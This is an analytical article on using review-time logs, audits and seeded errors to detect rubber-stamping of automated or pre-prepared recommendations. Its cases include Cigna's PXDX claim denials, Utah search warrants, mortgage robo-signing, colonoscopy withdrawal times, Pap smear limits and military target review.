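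Deciding before seeing the machine's advice adds time, but it also gives the reviewer an opinion to compare with that advice and leaves a record of the reviewer's initial judgment. Kim's aneurysm readers looked at the AI's marks first, which may be one reason the trainees followed so many false ones. Gommers and her colleagues are running further studies on whether to show AI results as soon as a case opens or only when the reader asks for them, according to the Radiological Society of North America.

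A direct test would randomly give reviewers, say, 10, 30 or 90 seconds for the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and count how many wrong ones they accepted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong acceptances from 40% to 30%, the test would need about 350 readings of wrong recommendations at each time limit, and more if each person supplied many of them. The ultrasound study had 198 AI-assisted readings of cases the software got wrong, and the aneurysm study had 90 of scans with false marks.

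Researchers could reach 350 sooner by making more of the recommendations wrong, but this changes how people behave. Al-Bazzaz's radiologists were not told that half of the women had cancer, but they seem to have worked it out during the study. Before they had any AI help, they caught 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. The radiologists who first read the same images in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, caught 61% and cleared 98%, though they also had earlier images and notes on symptoms. If every second recommendation were wrong, reviewers would probably become more suspicious than they are at work.

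Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, Kim and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues tested radiologists, and Benk and Miller tested members of the public. None recruited soldiers or intelligence officers, so their results apply to targeting only by analogy. The radiologists could see the evidence that would expose an error, which B. mostly could not. The volunteers could also reject a suggestion without consequences for themselves. An officer under pressure to produce targets, as B. was, might accept more wrong recommendations than a volunteer, however long the check lasted.

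## Time records as proof in insurance, warrant and mortgage cases

Researchers running a reader study know the right diagnosis and can set the pace, but people who accuse an insurer or a court of rubber-stamping usually have only the organisation's own records of who signed what and when. Such records, and testimony about them, have come up in American disputes over health insurance claims, police search warrants and home foreclosures. Software made the recommendations only in the insurance disputes, but in all three, people had to approve large numbers of documents that somebody else had prepared.

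### Cigna and the 1.2-second average

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna's PXDX system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those for which Cigna will pay for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis is not on the list, the software marks the claim for denial and a doctor employed by Cigna signs off. According to internal documents, Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

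ProPublica cites the documents for the 1.2-second figure but does not give the calculation. The simplest method would be to divide the time doctors spent signing by the number of claims they signed. At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. Former employees said that doctors signed in batches, and one described the pace: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." That is 0.2 seconds per claim. A doctor who signs 50 claims a minute in batches averages 1.2 seconds per claim without looking at any one of them for that long.

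Cigna's monthly scorecards support a similar conclusion without relying on that average. Cigna sent them to its doctors to show how many PXDX cases each had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked eight hours a day for 40 days and done nothing else, she would have had 9.5 seconds per claim. Two colleagues, with more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 denials, would have had at most about 14 and 18 seconds. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about these numbers.

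Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said the system did not stop anyone getting care, because the reviews took place after treatment. When ProPublica asked whether doctors could reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" and declined to explain further.

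Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said that PXDX claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He defended the practice, arguing that the list picked out claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that making doctors check each one would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors.

That defence is reasonable if a denial depends only on the codes. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, use a system that automatically blocks payment for wrongly coded claims but does not reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna's denials gave a medical reason. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain, received a letter signed by a Cigna doctor refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test because it was not "medically necessary". The test had already confirmed a deficiency.

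Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The first doctor had signed the denial without the file and missed information that mattered. However, the second doctor cited the records and still reached the wrong answer, so opening the file did not guarantee a good decision.

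Cigna had a financial reason not to open files. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list, and it went on to do so. Officials had estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim. Former executives said that the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. On those figures, the change would save money only if hardly anyone looked at the files.

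### The lawsuits over PXDX

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. The company called the suit "baseless" and said it wrongly assumed that every claim went through PXDX, when only a small subset of services did, according to Hilton, in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Judge Dale Drozd later accepted this argument for three plaintiffs, who lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment. He also rejected some claims as filed too late. An average review time over 300,000 denials cannot establish that a particular patient's claim was one of them.

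The rest of the case continued. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs described it as a challenge to denials "en masse without meaningful medical review". A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 12 August 2026 dismissed one plaintiff and left two. By 24 August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of that date. The two sides had also agreed that Cigna's witnesses would testify only once for this case and a similar class action in Connecticut. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

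The type of evidence matters more because the proposed class is large. If Cigna's doctors signed every PXDX denial without opening the file, all the members have the same complaint, and one set of documents could prove it. If some doctors opened some files, a short average review time would not show which members' files were opened, and the court would have to work that out.

Cigna's former executives pointed out that patients could appeal, but few do. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the plaintiffs' estimate that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims. For 300,000 denials, that would mean 15,000 appeals by Cigna's estimate or 600 by the plaintiffs', and even by Cigna's, no doctor would look at the file in 95% of cases.

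### Search warrants in Utah

Police in Utah apply for search warrants through an electronic system. An officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts that justify the search, and the system alerts the judge on call. Review time runs from when the judge clicks on the document to when the judge issues the warrant, or denies the application and gives a reason. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained these timestamps, accurate to the second, for about 33,500 applications that 119 judges reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020.

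| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean, without 17 extreme times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by police | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

The recorded times included any interruptions while the document was open and the clicks needed to issue the warrant, so de Figueiredo and colleagues treat each time as the longest the review could have taken. However, some judges reported that the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the clock and made the recorded time too short. The researchers found no evidence of this, but acknowledged that their copy of the data probably would not have shown it.

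Judges took more than twice as long to deny a warrant as to approve one. Having to give a reason may explain part of the difference. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. In principle a denial could be faster, since a judge can refuse a warrant over one missing element but must find every element to approve it.

### Comparing time with length

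The researchers also had the text of most approved affidavits, so they could compare review time with word count. Across individual warrants, the correlation was 0.069, close to zero. They concluded that longer affidavits did not generally get longer reviews, although length did matter in some analyses that controlled for other factors.

That correlation probably understates the relationship. Some approvals took many hours, presumably because a judge left the document open, and a few such times can hide the pattern in the rest. The study's medians by type of crime show a clearer pattern. The last column divides the median length by the median time, which gives only a rough pace.

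| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median approval time | Implied words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

Judges typically spent longer on the types of warrant with longer affidavits, at a pace somewhat above the usual adult range of 175 to 300 words per minute. They had good reason to read some parts faster than others, because about half of a typical affidavit is standard wording, the officer's qualifications and similar material. When software was used to isolate the facts, the median length fell from 979 words to 465. An average reader would need just under two minutes for 465 words, so the median approval time of three minutes is weak evidence that the typical judge skipped the facts.

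The fastest reviews are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping. Judges decided 3,684 applications in a minute or less. The researchers looked more closely at 1,863 of the approvals, leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The median affidavit in this group had 1,008 words, and the median review lasted 43 seconds. Even at the laboratory limit of 1,200 words per minute, reading 1,008 words would take 50 seconds. To scan just the 438 words of facts in 43 seconds, a judge would have had to go at about 610 words per minute, close to the speed at which people search for particular words.

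In one case, a judge approved a nighttime no-knock search in 46 seconds. The affidavit's detailed facts ran to nearly 2,700 words, which would take two and a quarter minutes to read at the laboratory limit. The judge can't have read them all, unless they had seen the text elsewhere.

De Figueiredo and colleagues then read 40 of these fast approvals. One, which a judge had approved in 39 seconds, authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" without saying whose it was. The researchers thought the mistake was probably harmless, but a judge who read the warrant would have noticed it. Most other problems they found were minor, such as confusing wording. They also read 231 approved warrants chosen at random and found several with thin justifications. They did not report error rates that would show whether the faster approvals contained more mistakes.

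### Objections to the Utah study

Judges and lawyers who saw early results objected that many warrants are simple. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested this objection by recalculating the median approval time, originally 2 minutes 50 seconds, after excluding various kinds of easy cases.

| Approvals included | Median time |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Without drink-driving warrants | 3:11 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |
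| Without affidavits at least 90% similar to another | 2:38 |

The kinds of easy cases that the researchers could identify explain little of the speed. Their text analysis covered only approved warrants, because the state does not keep the affidavits that judges reject. They also admitted that they had no standard for how long a review should take.

Review times and approval rates varied widely among judges with similar work. The slowest took up to ten times as long as the fastest in the same district, and approval rates ranged from below 80% to nearly 100%. De Figueiredo and colleagues see this variation as evidence against pure rubber-stamping by judges in general, but suspect that judges who approved everything may have treated review as a formality.

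The Utah Judiciary disputes the findings. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had told the researchers about inaccuracies in their data almost a year before publication, and that they chose not to make its suggested corrections. Its own data gave an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. The statement does not identify the inaccuracies.

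The mean of 12 minutes and the median of three may not conflict, because extremely long times can raise a mean well above the median. The study's mean fell from nearly 23 minutes to 9 when 17 extreme times were removed. The same difference appears in earlier figures from the Salt Lake Tribune (2018), which reported that Utah judges averaged about eight minutes per warrant in the year from April 2017 but approved nearly 60% of them in under three.

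Fast warrant review also predates electronic warrants by many years. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online legal journal, thinks the problems in Utah probably exist in other states.

More review time would not have prevented every bad warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues begin with the case of Breonna Taylor, whom police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot dead during a raid on her home in 2020. The judge who approved the raid reportedly signed five warrants in 12 minutes. Investigators later found that officers had lied to obtain the warrant, and a judge who reads a plausible lie carefully may still believe it. But a careful reader could have noticed that the affidavit contained little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous, which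 police needed to show before entering without knocking.

The timing data led campaigners to propose requiring judges to explain in writing why they had approved a warrant (Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). An explanation that mentions facts from the affidavit is some evidence that the judge read them, which a timestamp alone can't provide. An explanation would be less useful if the judge copied the officer's words, as many apparently did when they issued the warrants.

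### Mortgage affidavits that nobody had read

In many American states, a lender must go to court to repossess a home. The lender often proves the debt with an affidavit from an employee who swears to know the facts of the borrower's account. In depositions (testimony under oath before a trial) that became public in 2010, bank employees described signing thousands of foreclosure documents a month, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

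Someone who signs 5,000 documents in a 160-hour month has less than two minutes for each, which may be enough to compare a few figures with those on a screen. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified in a Maine case that he checked the figures in the affidavits. Apart from the figures, the borrower's name and his own authority to sign, he did not know what the documents contained. He also signed without the notary present, although the notary certified that he had sworn to the contents in person.

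The Maine court set aside its judgment against the homeowner. Several large lenders paused foreclosures that autumn while they reviewed their paperwork. They argued that the faults were procedural because the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments. Most borrowers may have been behind, but the affidavits were still defective. A court accepts an affidavit instead of a live witness because the signer claims to know the facts, and these signers did not know them.

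The number of signatures gave the homeowners' lawyers a reason to ask questions, but the answers under oath did much more damage. Once a signer testified that he had not read an affidavit, the lawyers no longer had to argue about how long it takes to read one.

### Why an unopened file is stronger evidence

Someone who relies on a short review time as proof has to estimate the minimum time a real check takes, and the other side can always reply that an expert would be quicker. Evidence that the reviewer never opened the file avoids that argument, because even an experienced doctor can't learn what is in a record without seeing it.

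| Case | Evidence about the check | What the defence can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Utah warrant | The judge opened 2,700 words of facts and approved in 46 seconds | The judge skimmed and found the essential facts |
| Mortgage affidavit | The signer checked the figures and did not read the rest | The borrower really did owe the money |
| Cigna denial | Doctors signed batches without opening patient files, according to former staff | The decision depended only on the codes |

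The judge argues that the check was good enough. The other two concede that nobody checked the rest of the document or the patient's file, but argue that nobody needed to. A critic can answer that by showing which errors the file would have revealed, as van Terheyden's medical record did. His case shows that such errors occurred, but not how often.

An unopened file would have a very high likelihood ratio in the earlier odds calculation, because careful reviewers almost never leave a file unopened when the likely errors can be found only there. It is therefore very strong evidence of rubber-stamping, even if rubber-stamping seemed unlikely beforehand.

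Using time records as proof depends on a complete log, since the reviewer may have read the file elsewhere. The Cigna evidence is fairly strong because it doesn't come only from a log. The system's designer said that doctors didn't review the files, and former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

The 1.2-second average also limits how many files Cigna's doctors could have opened. If a proper review of a patient's records takes five minutes, the 100 hours spent on all 300,000 claims would cover only 1,200 of them, or 0.4%. Cigna could dispute the five minutes, but at one minute per file the share would still be only 2%.

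A record that a reviewer opened a file is much weaker evidence of a careful review than an unopened file is of no review. In Utah, timing could start only when a judge opened the affidavit, so the judge had opened the file in all 3,684 reviews that lasted a minute or less.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

The main European and British rules on human review concern the reviewer's power, knowledge and influence on the result. Review time is at most evidence of these, and none of the rules includes it as a criterion.

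Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. European regulators' guidelines on the article state that human oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who signs without opening a file that contains relevant data would fail that last requirement.

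In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the software's findings, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court decided that the staff's involvement was not much more than "a purely symbolic act". On the same day, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers. Neither ruling set a minimum review time. The Uber drivers won without a log of review times because Uber had failed to show that its reviewers made a real difference.

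The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The test is how much the score influences the lender's decision, not how long the lender takes.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on many automated decisions but kept safeguards such as the right to contest them. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act has no time requirement, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so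 they could presumably add one.

The EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit and policing. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them properly. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. The EU has postponed these duties, and the earliest will apply from December 2027.

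The Act has more specific rules for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The system must also log when each use started and ended, and who verified the results. An investigator could use these logs to estimate review time, but one period of use may include many matches, so the start and end times would not show how long anyone spent on a particular face.

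American insurance rules also address the quality of the review. California requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of a claim. Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica it was hard to imagine that spending "only seconds" on medical records would comply. Maryland's law on group health plans requires company doctors to be objective and flexible in evaluating each case. The state's insurance regulator said they would have difficulty meeting that requirement if they were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software without any additional review".

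## Minimum times, workload caps and routine monitoring

None of these laws specifies how long a reviewer should spend. American medicine has gone further, with a minimum time for colonoscopies and a daily limit on cervical smears. Its experience suggests what happens when an organisation acts on review times instead of only collecting them.

### The six-minute colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while pulling the camera back. The withdrawal time is how long the pulling back takes. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. As with the review of a machine recommendation, outsiders can't easily tell whether the doctor looked properly, and a missed growth may be discovered only years later.

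The standard for colonoscopy withdrawal time began with thin evidence. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* (Rex, 2023) describes research from 1997 in which patients had two examinations in a row. The first examination missed 24% of the adenomas, and individual doctors' miss rates ranged from 17% to 48%. The two doctors who missed the fewest took about eight minutes to withdraw the colonoscope from a normal bowel. Largely because of those two doctors' times, an American task force recommended an average of 6 to 10 minutes in 2002.

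*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (Barclay, Vicari and colleagues, 2006) provided better evidence by timing 12 experienced doctors at a practice in Rockford, Illinois. Across 2,053 first-time screenings, doctors who averaged at least six minutes withdrawing the scope found growths in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for faster doctors. Barclay and colleagues called their study preliminary, but that year two American medical societies made six minutes the recommended minimum.

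The Rockford doctors chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have found more because they were more thorough, for instance in washing the bowel wall and looking behind its folds. NEJM Journal Watch asked whether longer withdrawals improve detection or are "simply markers" of a more thorough examination. Several later studies changed how long doctors took.

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
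| A hospital asked all 42 of its doctors to take at least 7 minutes | Compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%, but the number of polyps found per examination did not rise |
| The Rockford group adopted an 8-minute minimum, with 2 minutes for each section of bowel and a protocol for careful inspection | Doctors found more growths than before |
| A trial of 1,027 patients randomly assigned 6 or 9 minutes, with a timer to guide the speed | Doctors found adenomas in 27.1% of patients at 6 minutes and 36.6% at 9 |
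| A trial of 200 patients randomly assigned 3 or 6 minutes, then a second look | Doctors missed 48% of adenomas at 3 minutes and 23% at 6 |

*Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) reports the hospital's result, which covers 23,910 examinations. If time alone had caused the whole Rockford gap of 16.5 percentage points, lengthening the remaining 35% of examinations should have raised the share of patients with a growth by about six points. The comparison is rough because the hospital counted polyps per examination and used a seven-minute cutoff, but a large improvement should still have been visible.

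The Rockford protocol, described in *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection*, changed how doctors inspected the colon as well as how long they took, so the improvement can't be attributed to time alone. The randomised trials are better evidence that time itself helps. In *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2022), the detection rate rose most among less experienced doctors, from 23.5% to 36.8%. In the smaller trial, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, even four highly skilled doctors missed twice as much when they had three minutes.

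These results are compatible. Extra time gives a doctor the chance to see more, and the trials controlled how that time was spread over the withdrawal. The hospital asked only for a total time, which a doctor could reach by moving slowly past the easy parts. Many of its doctors were also already taking seven minutes, and the benefit of another minute may be smaller at that point.

### What the clock counted

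*Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* (Khader, Artoul and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, analysed 31,780 examinations at seven Israeli units. Doctors found adenomas in 8% of the fastest quarter of examinations and 36% of the slowest quarter. But removing a growth takes time, so finding one makes an examination longer, and logged times can easily make slower examination look more effective than it is.

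To avoid this problem, Khader and colleagues calculated each doctor's average time only from examinations in which the doctor found no polyp and took no tissue, then compared it with how often that doctor found adenomas across all patients. The rates were 14.6%, 21.0%, 22.2% and 23.6%, from the fastest quarter of doctors to the slowest. The gap was 9 points instead of 29, and most of it lay between the fastest quarter and the next. Detection rose only slowly once doctors averaged more than about seven minutes.

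Offices that review machine recommendations should make the same correction. Rejecting a recommendation often means writing a reason, which may be partly why Utah's judges took longer over denials. If an office counts rejections in its review times, a reviewer who rejects more will seem to read more slowly than colleagues who read at the same speed. Timing only approved items removes most of the difference.

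The Israeli log also contained inflated withdrawal times. In 2,173 examinations, the software could not confirm when the doctor reached the far end of the bowel and usually counted nearly the whole procedure as withdrawal. The median recorded withdrawal time was 12.25 minutes for those examinations and 6.62 minutes for the rest, so under a minimum time the faulty records would have looked like the most careful work.

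American societies no longer judge colonoscopies mainly by withdrawal time. In 2015 they made the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one adenoma, the preferred measure of quality, and suggested using short withdrawal times to help explain a low rate. The 2024 update raised the recommended average withdrawal time to eight minutes but did not make it a priority measure (Rex 2024, *ASGE/ACG Quality Task Force Updates Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*). Only 20 of the 107 doctors in Khader's main comparison averaged that long.

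A detection-rate target could also lead a doctor to rush the rest of an examination after finding one adenoma, because the patient already counts toward the rate. Rex knows of only one clear case of this in the research, and thinks it probably happened because American insurers generally pay only for the first polyp removed.

### Waiting out the clock

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Without a target, review time is long mostly because the reviewer is doing something, such as reading a letter. Review time predicts quality because reading takes time and improves the review. A minimum changes the time directly, and a reviewer can meet it without reading.

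Suppose an office disables the "approve" button for the first 60 seconds. A hurried reviewer can open 20 files in separate windows, answer email for a minute, then approve them all in the next 40 seconds. The log will record at least a minute per file, though the reviewer spent two seconds on each.

In the earlier example, 30% of reviews were cursory and most of those took under 20 seconds. If the software makes everyone wait 20 seconds, every review takes at least that long and 30% are still cursory, so the log no longer helps to tell cursory reviews from careful ones.

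An auditor can still look for signs that reviewers are waiting out the minimum time. If a reviewer's logged times add up to more than their working hours, some files were open at the same time. Review times may also bunch just above the minimum. If few reviews used to end between 60 and 65 seconds and a third now do, reviewers are probably waiting for the button.

A minimum time also takes time away from difficult items. Making a reviewer spend 60 seconds on each of 300 duplicate invoices uses five hours, even if ten seconds each would have been enough. Requiring the steps of the check is more useful, as the Rockford protocol did by giving each section of bowel its own two minutes. An official reviewing a benefits file could have to enter the date of the family's latest letter before approving. The official would then have to open the letter, though might still not read it carefully. Experiments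 with enforced waiting also suggest that a delay works best when the person uses it to form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation.

Observing people may improve their work more than setting a minimum time. Rex describes a study that recorded colonoscopies on video, first without the doctors' knowledge and then with it. The doctors generally knew how to examine the bowel well but did not always do so until they knew about the recording.

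### A daily limit on smear slides

A cap limits how many items a reviewer may decide, whereas a content moderator's quota sets a minimum. The best-known American example came out of a scandal over cervical smears (Pap tests). A technician searches the cells on a slide for signs of cancer, and only a few of many thousands may be abnormal. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Walt Bogdanich described laboratories where overworked technicians, some paid by the slide, rushed their work and missed cancers. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the following year.

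Under the resulting federal rules, a technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work. That allows an average of 4 minutes 48 seconds per slide. Technicians who work shorter days get a proportionally lower limit, and slides read at a second laboratory count towards it. Supervisors must also set a personal limit for each technician, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months. The rules forbid laboratories from using the maximum as a performance target.

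Some laboratories now use software that scans each slide and picks out a small number of areas, 22 in one widely used system, for the technician to look at. Regulators count these slides according to how much the technician examines:

| What the technician examines | Counts as | Most slides in a day | Average time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole slide | 1 slide | 100 | 4 min 48 s |
| Only the areas the software selects | ½ slide | 200 | 2 min 24 s |
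| The selected areas, then the whole slide | 1½ slides | 66 | 7 min 16 s |

This is a sensible way to count machine recommendations because it measures the person's work rather than the number of decisions. But a technician who sees something odd and examines the whole slide uses up an extra full slide of the allowance, enough for two more software-selected reviews. A technician who does this for one slide in five can finish about 143 in a day, while a colleague who never does can finish 200, so the more careful technician looks slow if the laboratory expects 200.

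A cap gives reviewers enough time, but they may not use it. B., the Israeli officer who reported spending 20 seconds per target, did dozens of checks a day, so a daily limit of 100 would not have affected him. Besides the cap, the American rules require checks on technicians' work. Someone qualified must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that technicians call negative, including some chosen at random. When a patient turns out to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years. Technicians also take an annual test on slides with known diagnoses.

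### Alerts that nobody reads

Hospital prescribing software interrupts doctors with pop-up warnings, for example that two drugs interact. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to judge these warnings by their dwell time, which is the time between an alert appearing and the doctor closing it. The median was about eight seconds for nearly 26,000 drug-interaction alerts.

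At a large academic health system in 2015 and 2016, clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. An average reader can read about 12 words in that time. A doctor who has seen the same warning 40 times may recognise it from its title, so closing it quickly doesn't prove carelessness. But if doctors can dismiss an alert without reading it, it probably contains nothing useful to them.

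Hospitals can therefore use very short overrides to find bad alerts without judging whether any individual doctor was careless. They can group alerts by type and calculate the share that doctors override within three seconds. If one type appears 5,000 times a month and doctors dismiss 90% of its alerts that quickly, while another appears 200 times and doctors typically spend 12 seconds on each alert, the hospital should look at the more frequent one first. A pharmacist would then need to check how often its warnings were right, so the hospital can decide whether to remove a useless alert or redesign an important one that nobody reads.

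Dwell time depends on more than the content of an alert. At the same health system, alerts that needed more than one click lasted a median of 6.7 seconds, including the time spent clicking. In an experiment with 127 university students doing simulated prescribing, the median time per alert was 15.6 seconds for those who saw few alerts and 10.2 seconds for those who saw many. Making the alerts more relevant did not change the time. A person who has seen many irrelevant warnings may read an important one just as quickly.

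Logs can also record what a doctor did next. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracks 616 messages that primary care doctors opened and reports that they went straight to the patient's record after 34% of them. The share was 28% for messages that only gave information and 55% for those recommending a medicine. When doctors did not go on to the record, they kept the message on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. That may be enough for a message that needs no action, but a doctor who doesn't open the record can't check a recommended medicine against it.

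### A monitoring scheme for a targeting unit

An intelligence unit that reviews machine-generated targets could combine these records. Each makes up for a weakness in another, and a reviewer would find it harder to fake them all consistently than to fake one. The scheme below is a proposal based on the evidence so far, not a description of any army's system.

| Record | How to collect it | What should prompt questions | How a reviewer could fake it |
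|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Count active time, and only for the file in front | The same time on easy and hard items | Leaving a file open |
| Sources opened | Log each recording, image and report | Approval from the machine's summary alone | Clicking through files without reading |
| Agreement rate | Count recommendations accepted unchanged | Near-total agreement when audits find errors | Rejecting a few at random |
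| Stated reason | Ask for a fact and where it came from | Repeated wording, or a fact from an unopened source | Copying the machine's explanation |

Somebody has to label items as easy or hard before the unit can compare them. The labels should be based on signs of difficulty such as conflicting sources, old intelligence or another person with the same name. They should not be based on the machine's confidence score, which may be high even when the machine is wrong, as when a file classes a school as a military building. Reviewers should not see the labels, or they may learn to wait longer on hard files. The unit should also assign items at random, so that differences between reviewers don't come from the mix of cases they were given.

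The following data are invented. Two analysts each review 200 nominations in a week, 160 easy and 40 hard.

| Invented data for one week | Reviewer P | Reviewer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time, all items | 90 s | 90 s |
| Mean time, easy items | 90 s | 45 s |
| Mean time, hard items | 90 s | 270 s |
| Mean time, hard items approved | 90 s | 230 s |
| Underlying intelligence opened, easy items | 16 of 160 | 40 of 160 |
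| Underlying intelligence opened, hard items | 4 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Easy items approved | 158 of 160 | 158 of 160 |
| Hard items approved | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Reasons citing a source the reviewer opened, hard items | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

P and Q look alike on average review time. Both meet a 40-second minimum on average, and neither comes close to a daily cap of 100. The difference appears only when easy and hard items are timed separately. Q takes six times as long on hard items as on easy ones, while P takes no longer. Q still spent 230 seconds on the hard items that ended in approval, so rejection paperwork does not explain the gap.

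Because the items were assigned at random, P's approvals are informative too. If Q was right to reject a quarter of the hard items, P should have received about ten bad ones. The chance that P's 40 contained none is roughly one in 100,000. Either P missed bad items or Q rejects too many good ones. To find out which, a senior analyst could review some hard items from both without seeing their decisions.

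P may have a good explanation, such as having used another system to read the intelligence before the nominations arrived. The log is a reason to ask P, but any conclusion should rest on the senior analyst's review. If most of the unit behaves like P, the cause is more likely to be the deadline or a screen that makes the underlying files hard to reach.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend tracking review time, disagreement and requests for more information, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data for performance evaluation. They also expect Goodhart's law to apply. If a unit ranked analysts by the ratio of hard-item to easy-item time, analysts would soon wait longer on files that looked difficult.

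### Adding seeded errors

The logs don't show whether a recommendation was correct, but the unit can also seed the recommendations with known errors and count how many each analyst catches. Suppose it adds four a week to each analyst's 200 items, and after five weeks P has caught 1 of 20 and Q has caught 15. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 24% for P and 53% to 89% for Q, so the difference is clear even with 20 seeded errors each. Measuring Q's rate to within ten percentage points either way would take about 60 to 70 seeded errors, or about four months at this pace.

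The unit could get there sooner by adding 20 seeded errors a week, but, as in the reader studies, frequent errors could change how people behave. It should also count rejections of sound recommendations, because an analyst who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

Reviewing 60 seeds at 90 seconds each takes only an hour and a half. Making them takes longer, because a convincing file needs matching recordings, images and dates. If each takes an analyst two hours, 60 take 120 hours, though several reviewers can check the same set. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the style of the fakes, or come to resent being tricked.

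The kind of error seeded matters more than the number. Officers who checked only that a target was a man would have caught every woman seeded into the Lavender list. A file in which a militant's phone had passed to his brother would have tested whether officers caught the mistake that B. said was most common. The unit should therefore seed errors like those its audits have found, and update them as new ones emerge.

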